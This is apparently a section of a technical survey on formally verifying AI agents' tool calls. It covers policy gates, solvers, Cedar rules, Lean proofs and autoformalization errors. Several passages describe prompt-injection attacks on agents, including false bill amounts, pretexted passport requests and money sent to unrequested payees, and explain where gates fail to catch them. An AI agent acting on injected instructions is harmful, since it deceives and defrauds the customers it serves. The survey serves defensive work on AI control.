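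The agent changed no data in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the gate. The harm was in what it wrote, such as a false bill amount, a request for passport details under a pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. A gate that checks tool calls can't stop these attacks, however good its rules are.

### Rules that a model extracts from a policy

A model drafted LeanGuard's 45 τ²-bench rules, and people corrected them by hand. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of having a program make the corrections instead. In their system, a language model reads each clause of a policy five times and turns it into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then checks each candidate against the list of tools and the arguments they accept, and repairs or rejects any rule that can't work. The final policy keeps the rules that appeared in most of the five readings.

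The program found structural defects in 36.7% of the 79 airline candidates and 13.2% of the 53 retail candidates. These rules referred to real tools but could not work as intended. One retail clause, for example, requires authenticating the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because this included the two lookup tools that authenticate customers, no conversation could have got past that point. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. Another candidate would have required a customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

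Many candidates were duplicates from the repeated readings, and only 10 airline and 5 retail rules remained. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues ran the process without them on another set of candidates. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules it produced could never have worked. A larger, more capable model made some of the same mistakes. The checks only compare names, so they need no solver. However, they examine one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

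Some compiled rules run correctly but enforce the opposite of what the policy means. One telecom clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should request it. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations in which agents had succeeded without a gate. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

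A proof like LeanGuard's would catch neither mistake, because it shows only that the gate follows its rules. Generating a proof for each rule doesn't necessarily help either. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a Lean program to check calls and a proof that the program matches the specification. If the model misread the policy when it wrote the specification, the proof can still be valid.

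Yu and colleagues measured violations with handwritten rules that were separate from the gate's. On airline tasks, 66.3% of an agent's changes broke a rule without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the system had never turned into rules.

The rates without the gate depend on how one reads the confirmation requirement. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate is 36.8% and the retail rate is 13.6%, and both still fall with the gate. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, which explains part of the improvement.

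Although the agent did less with the gate, it completed 47.6% of airline tasks, compared with 39.2% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but its probability of succeeding three times in a row rose more clearly, from 23% to 37%. On retail tasks, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues explain how blocking calls can make an agent more successful. The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out forbidden changes without returning an error, and 78% of the failures they saw with one small model left the database wrong with no error message. A gate blocks such a change and returns an error that the agent can respond to. With four handwritten gates, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks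 were correct. Another gate's blocks were correct only 5% of the time. The gates helped little where the tools already enforced the rules.

### When the gate blocks legitimate work

The airline in τ²-bench lets passengers with basic economy tickets move to a better cabin if they keep the same flights. A rule compiled by Yu and colleagues' system blocked these upgrades. The researchers' handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so the measurements counted the upgrades as violations. Having a second version of the rules gave no protection against this error, just as nanoda gave none against the bug it shared with Lean's kernel. The researchers found the error only by looking at individual refusals.

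A gate sometimes lacks the facts to tell legitimate work from an attack. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for an AI banking assistant that lets it pay only people the customer has named or paid before. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the gate and in none with it. But the gate also refuses the payment in one ordinary task, where the customer asks the assistant to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. It refuses because an attacker can put an account number in a bill too.

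The assistant's success rate on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 tasks, the drop could be due to chance. In other parts of the benchmark, where agents often have to act on names or addresses they find while reading, the drop was as large as 76 percentage points. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the rules still let the assistant send money to someone the customer had paid before but had not asked to pay now.

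Rules not written for a particular business have a similar problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested such rules on recorded runs and found that they mostly reacted to the type of action, much as a simple list of dangerous tools would. They fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). Rules that compared data between calls or used timing better distinguished attacks from ordinary work.

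### A solver at every call

The gates described so far only evaluate rules on known values. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) instead send each proposed tool call to the SMT solver Z3. A language model reads the conversation and fills in the facts the policy needs, such as the age of the booking. Z3 then looks for values of any remaining variables that would make the call comply with the policy. If it finds some, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the rules that conflict and can revise its plan up to three times.

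This check passes a call if Z3 finds any case that complies with the rule, whereas a whole plan passes only if no harmful run exists. If the model fails to extract whether the passenger has flown, Z3 can set the missing value to "not flown" and approve the cancellation. It would be safer to search for values that break the rule, because the gate would then block the call until someone supplied the missing fact.

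Certificates would add little to this design. When Z3 approves a call, it can return the values it found, and a simple program could check them against the rules. The weak points are the translation of the policy and the model that supplies the facts. An early translation, drafted with Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool, allowed cancellations within 24 hours but did not forbid later ones, so Z3 approved both. The researchers tightened such rules by hand, partly after seeing failures on the benchmark.

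The system was tested on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The solver reduced the share of the agent's changes that were invalid from about half to 29%. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct changes with the solver, and its overall success rate barely changed. That invalid rate is still high for a system that uses a solver at every call, but the solver probably isn't the reason.

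### Certificates for single actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives each action a certificate that records the states before and after it, with proofs that the action's precondition held beforehand and its postcondition held afterwards. The certificates form a chain, in which each must start from the state where the last one ended. A failed precondition stops the action before it runs. A postcondition failure is found only after the action has run, but it can still stop the next one.

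Koomullil first tried to test the checks by tricking an agent, GPT-5, into proposing unsafe actions, but it refused more than 95% of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's work with files. The certificate system blocked 12 of them (67%), well below the 95% target set before the experiment. A deny-list, which looks for forbidden patterns in commands, blocked 28%. The certificate system blocked none of six legitimate deletions and similar changes, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare.

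None of the six actions that got through broke a written rule. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the system correctly blocked the sixth deletion. The other action that got through moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on a file's age. The proofs were therefore correct in every case, and the system missed these actions because the rules didn't prohibit them, although Koomullil had called them unsafe.

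Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a better result on a much larger test. In this system, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them against limits such as a maximum dose of medication. Over 28,080 runs with four models, the system broke no constraint and succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 15.4% for safeguards written as generated code. When language models checked their own actions, performance fell by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A program can reliably order events and do arithmetic once it has the right facts. As with LeanGuard, the absence of violations covers only the constraints that someone wrote down.

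### Cedar and Amazon's policy controls

A solver is more useful before an agent starts work, for checking how a policy will treat every possible call. Amazon offers such checks in a product for companies that run agents. The company previewed it in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each request with rules in Cedar, an open-source language for deciding who may do what. The gateway blocks every request by default, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

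Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so a program can translate its rules into logic and analyse them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status, so it can never permit anything. Another rule applies to orders of at least 100 items *or* fewer than 100, so it permits every order.

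The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a discount does not apply to limited-edition products, and an editor limits this exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy would have refused, even though the added condition makes the policy look stricter. The analysis detects the change by considering all possible requests, which no set of test cases could do.

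These are real proofs about the text of a policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) also describes the Cedar language as formally verified. The rest of Amazon's guarantee relies on the company's own description of its product. The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, so a customer has to make sure the agent has no other route to its tools. Users can write a policy in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. AWS says the analysis makes these translations significantly more accurate but gives no figures. The analysis can find a rule that permits nothing, but it can't detect a limit mistyped as $5,000 instead of $500.

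AWS points out that some data in a request is more trustworthy than the rest. A customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the size of an order comes from the model's own call. Relying on the call is harmless for a limit on refunds, because the tool will pay the amount in the call. But another of AWS's examples forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old and takes the order date from the call. If the model gets the date wrong, the gateway may allow a late refund, which will go through unless the refund tool checks the date against the company's records.

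Another limitation is that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. Under a rule that permits refunds below $500, an agent can issue two refunds of $400 for the same order, because Cedar checks each one separately. A company can supply the total refunded so far as an extra fact, but then it has to trust the program that keeps the total. LeanGuard keeps a history for rules that depend on earlier requests, and Mondl and colleagues plan to add something similar to their system.

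That system turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar rules. One model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check them for contradictions and rules with no effect, and other models check whether the rules match the original text. The researchers applied it to a medical policy of 88 rules. An earlier team had formalized 23 of them by hand. The researchers then replayed recorded runs from a medical benchmark through the new rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent had tried to change a record, depending on the setup.

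Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. But a gate that blocked every change would score 100%, and they did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing anything. A live agent might have done so after a first refusal, but these runs were recorded, so the agent could not respond.

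### What a gate cannot require

A gate can't make an agent do something later, as in the earlier rule about reading a file back after writing it, so all of LeanGuard's operators refer to the past. A check of the whole plan can at least establish that the plan includes the later step.

Rule writers can partly get around this by blocking later actions until the agent takes the missing step. For example, if the agent must email a customer after cancelling a trip, the gate could refuse any further change to the customer's bookings until the agent has sent the email. This doesn't work if the cancellation was the agent's last task. The company could instead have an ordinary program send the email whenever the cancellation tool succeeds, so that sending it doesn't depend on the agent.

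A gate can also allow a step that makes a later, necessary step impossible. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, an agent cannot change an order again after changing its items. Yu and colleagues found that agents sometimes changed the items first and then could not update the delivery address. A gate would allow the first change, because it breaks no rule, and refuse the second. Checking the whole plan would reveal the problem before the agent changed anything, if the tool's contract includes the restriction.

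The damage can be worse when steps can't be undone. Suppose a passenger wants to move to a later flight, and the agent cancels the old booking before trying to buy the new one. The gate allows the cancellation, then blocks the purchase because the fare is above the limit. The passenger is left without a flight even though the agent obeyed every rule. An airline that foresees this can have the gate enforce a rule that the agent must book the new flight before cancelling the old one. A plan check could catch the mistake without that rule if the specification requires that a rebooked passenger always end up with a flight.

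However, a plan check must predict what the tools will return, and an agent often learns what the customer wants only during the conversation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no type of plan that allows both open-ended planning and complete checking in advance. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model reads the conversation and guides the agent through the whole workflow, including future steps. Its developers call it a probabilistic aid and say it should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

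## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Plan checks and policy gates both enforce formulas, and a small slip can give a formula a different meaning from the one its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how someone might misstate it in Lean, with two lines like these:

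```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement, because a statement only has to be well formed, but it would reject any attempted proof.

An agent rule can contain the same kind of slip. Suppose an airline wants no customer to receive two refunds, and a model translates the rule like this:

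*for all refunds r and s in the plan, customer(r) ≠ customer(s).*

Nothing prevents *r* and *s* from being the same refund, so a plan that pays even one refund breaks the rule.

Both mistakes make the formal statement too strong. Nobody can prove Buzzard's version, and the solver would reject every plan that includes a refund, so people would soon notice the mistakes. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice, because the proofs still succeed.

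### Statements that are too easy to prove

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version for even numbers *n* from 6 upwards. It requires odd primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, whereas a faithful version would require *p* + *q* = *n*. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so (3 + 3) − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the misleading version for every *n*.

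All six kernel checks on comparator's public website correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true as written. But 6 is the only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested that equals 3 + 3.

A policy gate written in Lean could contain the same mistake. If a translator writes the rule that a refund must equal the fare as fare − refund = 0, the gate will allow a £900 refund on a £300 ticket. In an SMT solver's language, where whole numbers can be negative, the same formula would be correct. Reviewers therefore need to know how each operation works in the language they are reading.

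A condition that can never hold also makes a statement trivial. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which researchers gave AI translators deliberately false steps. One was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. A translator called Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a trivially true theorem. Every specially trained translator in the test made silent corrections like this, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

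The airline's rule about partly flown trips could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a translator records the fraction of a trip the passenger has flown as a number from 0 to 1, and forbids cancellation when that number is strictly between 0 and 1. If it declares the number an integer, the only possible values are 0 and 1, so no trip counts as partly flown and every plan satisfies the rule. The overseer can catch this mistake by asking the solver for a case in which the rule applies.

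Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% kept their original meaning. They also cite tests in which models' descriptions of real software in a formal modelling language scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for conformance to the code. When researchers asked Claude to model the database Etcd's version of an algorithm, it essentially reproduced the version in the original research paper. A model that writes a contract for an airline's refund tool could likewise describe how refund tools usually behave instead of how that particular tool does.

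### What "checked in Lean" covers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena Project, 290 theorems came with such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. An overseer could similarly overestimate how much of a plan labelled "verified" had been checked if the certificate covered only one clause of the refund policy.

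Buzzard recommends checking whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* ran these checks on its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Programs can do all of these checks except whether the statements match, which requires a reader who understands both versions.

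That reader may have a lot to read, because a short statement can depend on long definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

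Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. That reasoning is sound for a theorem that claims a list is complete, since a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false. The same reasoning doesn't work for an agent's rules, because a mistake that weakens a rule makes compliance easier to prove.

Even when a Lean statement is right, its proof may follow a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

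Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof needs bounds on four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the Lean version needs bounds on five more. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, reached by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's check therefore doesn't cover the written proof, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The differences don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked.

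The certificate also does not cover the agent's explanation of its plan, so a customer who reads and approves only the explanation may be agreeing to something other than the certified plan.

### The ambiguity theorem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about ambiguity, which informally, they say, shows that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook that gives an equation *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*₉) = 0 and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which it has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*₉. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is elementary, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *N* and *r* don't exist. In that case, they argue, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the statement.

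The translator therefore has to work out whether *N* exists for whatever equation the textbook uses, and no algorithm can do this for every equation. By a known result, for any program there is an equation that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program finishes on input *n*. So *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even an imaginary device that could always tell whether a program finishes on a given input would not be enough, because it could only test the inputs one by one, and if the program finished on all of them, the testing would never end. Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" make the question harder, without limit.

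Lean doesn't stop a translator from getting this wrong. Its standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so there is no *N*, but Lean sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1 and accepts the identity.

The theorem assumes that a translator must answer every text of this kind with either a faithful translation or a statement that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I don't know", but such a translator leaves some translatable texts untranslated. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) proposes keeping a set of candidate readings for an ambiguous sentence and stating a policy for choosing among them.

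Another solution is to write the hidden assumption into the formal statement, as in "*N* exists, and (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1". The translator can write this without knowing whether *N* exists. If *N* doesn't exist, the statement is false and nobody will be able to prove it.

The theorem probably matters little for agent rules, because refund policies don't define amounts through equations in nine unknowns. Empty sets are a more practical danger. For example, a rule might require compensation to be at least the lowest fare on sale for the route. If every flight is sold out and the code sets the lowest fare to 0 by default, an agent can pay nothing and still satisfy the rule.

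### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Business policies are usually ambiguous in more ordinary ways. One airline's policy offers refunds for departures delayed by at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim. An, Bayless and colleagues (*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*) found this clause while testing Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy.

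A language model first translates the policy, passage by passage, into variables and rules for an SMT solver. Staff can then review the rules as formulas or as English sentences. A program builds these sentences from fixed templates, which avoids the risk of a language model misdescribing the rules. Staff can also test the rules on their own questions or on cases the solver generates.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service gives a verdict on a claim only if all three translations support that verdict. The service approves the answer only if the policy's rules, *M*, and the premise *P* together imply *C*.

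An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, using policy translations that nobody had reviewed. The table compares it with a language model that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations, at least two agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
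| Three translations, all agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Amazon's researchers report 99.4% soundness for the strictest setting, which means that 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. Soundness here is a rate rather than a logical guarantee. The researchers chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report how many valid answers the service approves. An overseer who lets an agent act on each approval should care more about the share of approvals that are wrong, which was 5.6%.

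Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed almost half of the correct ones. The service withheld approval from 85% of the valid answers. A chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise an answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the service itself did the checking. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so an agent that needed several rounds before every action would be slow.

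Human review of the rules increased correct approvals and reduced wrong ones. In the airline's policy, one sentence rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The model had translated both as absolute rules, so they contradicted each other. Finding and correcting such problems took several person-hours. Before the review, the service approved 11 of the 44 valid test answers and 2 of the other 18. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the valid ones and none of the others. However, the reviewers had seen some of the test answers while correcting the rules, and 18 cases are too few to show that wrong approvals are rare.

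Clearer wording can help even without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against company policies. In its tests, a language model was right 76.1% of the time when given the raw policy, and 84.4% of the time when also given a more explicit version of each rule.

### Testing rules against a world model

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tests of whether agents follow a manual, and compares two formal descriptions of the same policy. GPT-5.4 invents a task from a passage of the manual and writes checks on the record of tool calls. If the task is to supply a monitor that is in stock, for example, the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor, and it must not order a new one. GPT-5.4 also writes a world model from the same passage, separately from the checks.

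The solver Z3 then looks for disagreements between the checks and the world model. If the checks don't require the inventory lookup but the world model includes it, Z3 can find a sequence of calls that skips the lookup and still passes the checks. It also looks for sequences that the world model allows and only one check rejects, which may mean that the check is too strict. A language model decides which description is wrong and repairs it, for up to five rounds.

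Anand and colleagues kept 285 of 703 generated tests. They inspected every test that had passed automatically and removed a few with technical problems, but found none in which the checks and the world model contained the same invention. This is encouraging because one model wrote both. They didn't review the tests that remained in conflict, so some of those may have been correct. Z3 checked only sequences of up to 16 calls, and Anand and colleagues state that the method doesn't fully certify that the tests match the manual.

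An overseer could use the same comparison before deploying an agent. One model would write the rules from a policy, another would write the world model from the same policy, and a solver would look for a plan that only the rules or only the world model allows. A person could then decide which one is right by looking at a specific plan instead of two long sets of formulas.

### What each test can catch

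Suppose the airline with the five-hour rule means to refund only passengers who decide not to travel, but a model writes a formula that refunds everyone on a late flight.

If several models translate the rule separately, a solver can find any case on which their formulas differ. This works well for catching slips, such as "more than five hours" in place of "at least five". But it won't catch a missing travel condition if every model leaves it out. They may well all do so, because that clause of the policy doesn't mention it.

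It is also important to compare the formulas themselves, not just their verdicts on a few cases. Sankar and colleagues cite research on wrong translations that leave a solver's verdict unchanged. For example, the right formula and the wrong one both give a refund to a passenger who stayed at home after a ten-hour delay.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, starts from a single translation of a rule into a formula. A model translates the formula back into English and then translates that English into a new formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Before any repairs, between 44.7% and 66.2% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the set of rules.

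A failure doesn't show that the original formula is wrong, because a later step may have introduced the error. A pass can also be misleading, because the two formulas will match if the original translation is wrong but the later steps are accurate. The faulty refund formula would become "every passenger whose flight is at least five hours late gets a refund", which translates back into the same formula. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

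They also had a separate language model compare the English versions with the original rules. After repairs, rules that failed the solver's test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, so failing the test is some warning that the meaning has changed. The English version may be most useful to someone at the airline, who could see at once that the formal rule allows refunds for passengers who travelled.

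Specific cases can make a mistake easier to see. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which a model generates concrete examples and a solver checks the formula against them. Here, a useful test case would be a passenger who flew to Rome six hours late and then asked for a refund. But if the model that misread the rule also supplies the expected answer, that answer will probably repeat the mistake and grant the refund. It is safer to show the case and the formula's answer to someone who knows the policy.

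A solver can also find cases that people and models would miss. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $37.50 for admission in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models agreed with the chatbot, because the price without credits is $35.75. The solver found that $15 of credits, bought for $9, would lower the total to about $35.34, so the senior does have enough.

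This counterexample exposed a mistake in the answer, but the solver checked the answer only against the park's rules as given. If the park had never meant seniors to combine credits with their discount, the solver could not have detected that the rules were wrong, though a manager who saw the counterexample might well have noticed.

Tool contracts can be tested without relying on anyone's reading of a policy. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. An airline could do this with a test copy of its refund tool. The comparison would catch a contract that gets the tool's ordinary behaviour wrong, but it would probably miss rare events, such as a connection that fails just after a payment.

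Of these methods, only expert reading can supply a condition missing from both the text and the formula. It can also expose errors on a large scale. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users quickly found serious faults. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were complete, but one reader could not find one without a fatal error. A 13-million-line proof would be much harder to check this way, and experts can also miss errors. Yu and colleagues' handwritten airline rules contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades as the rules they were meant to test.

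### Why similar models make the same mistakes

The errors of several translators can be far from independent, as Amazon's results show. With one translation, the service wrongly approved 27 of 558 answers, or 4.8%. Requiring three translations to agree still left ten wrong approvals, when independent errors should have left less than one.

Some of those ten may have come from the policy's rules, which the service translated only once and then used for every answer. If a rule is wrong, three perfect translations of the answer will all lead to the same wrong verdict. The airline test suggests that this matters, since correcting the rules removed both of its wrong approvals. An overseer who has each plan translated several times should do the same for the policy.

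The translators may also misread a policy in the same way. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to fill a gap in the policy with the same common assumption. If most airlines' refund rules apply to any passenger on a late flight, several models may translate this airline's rule that way too. Using models from different companies should reduce the problem, but the sentence they translate would still be unclear.

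Having another model check the translation has the same weakness. Meta's project checked whether its translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty AI-written specifications for Rust programs.

Past decisions by the airline's staff would be a more independent test, because they don't depend on how a model reads the policy. Suppose staff have repeatedly refused refunds to passengers who travelled on late flights. Running those cases through the faulty formula would produce a refund each time, and someone could investigate the mismatch. Staff make mistakes too, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the formula or the staff were wrong. The records would also have to show whether the passenger travelled, which the airline might not have needed to note with a refund request.
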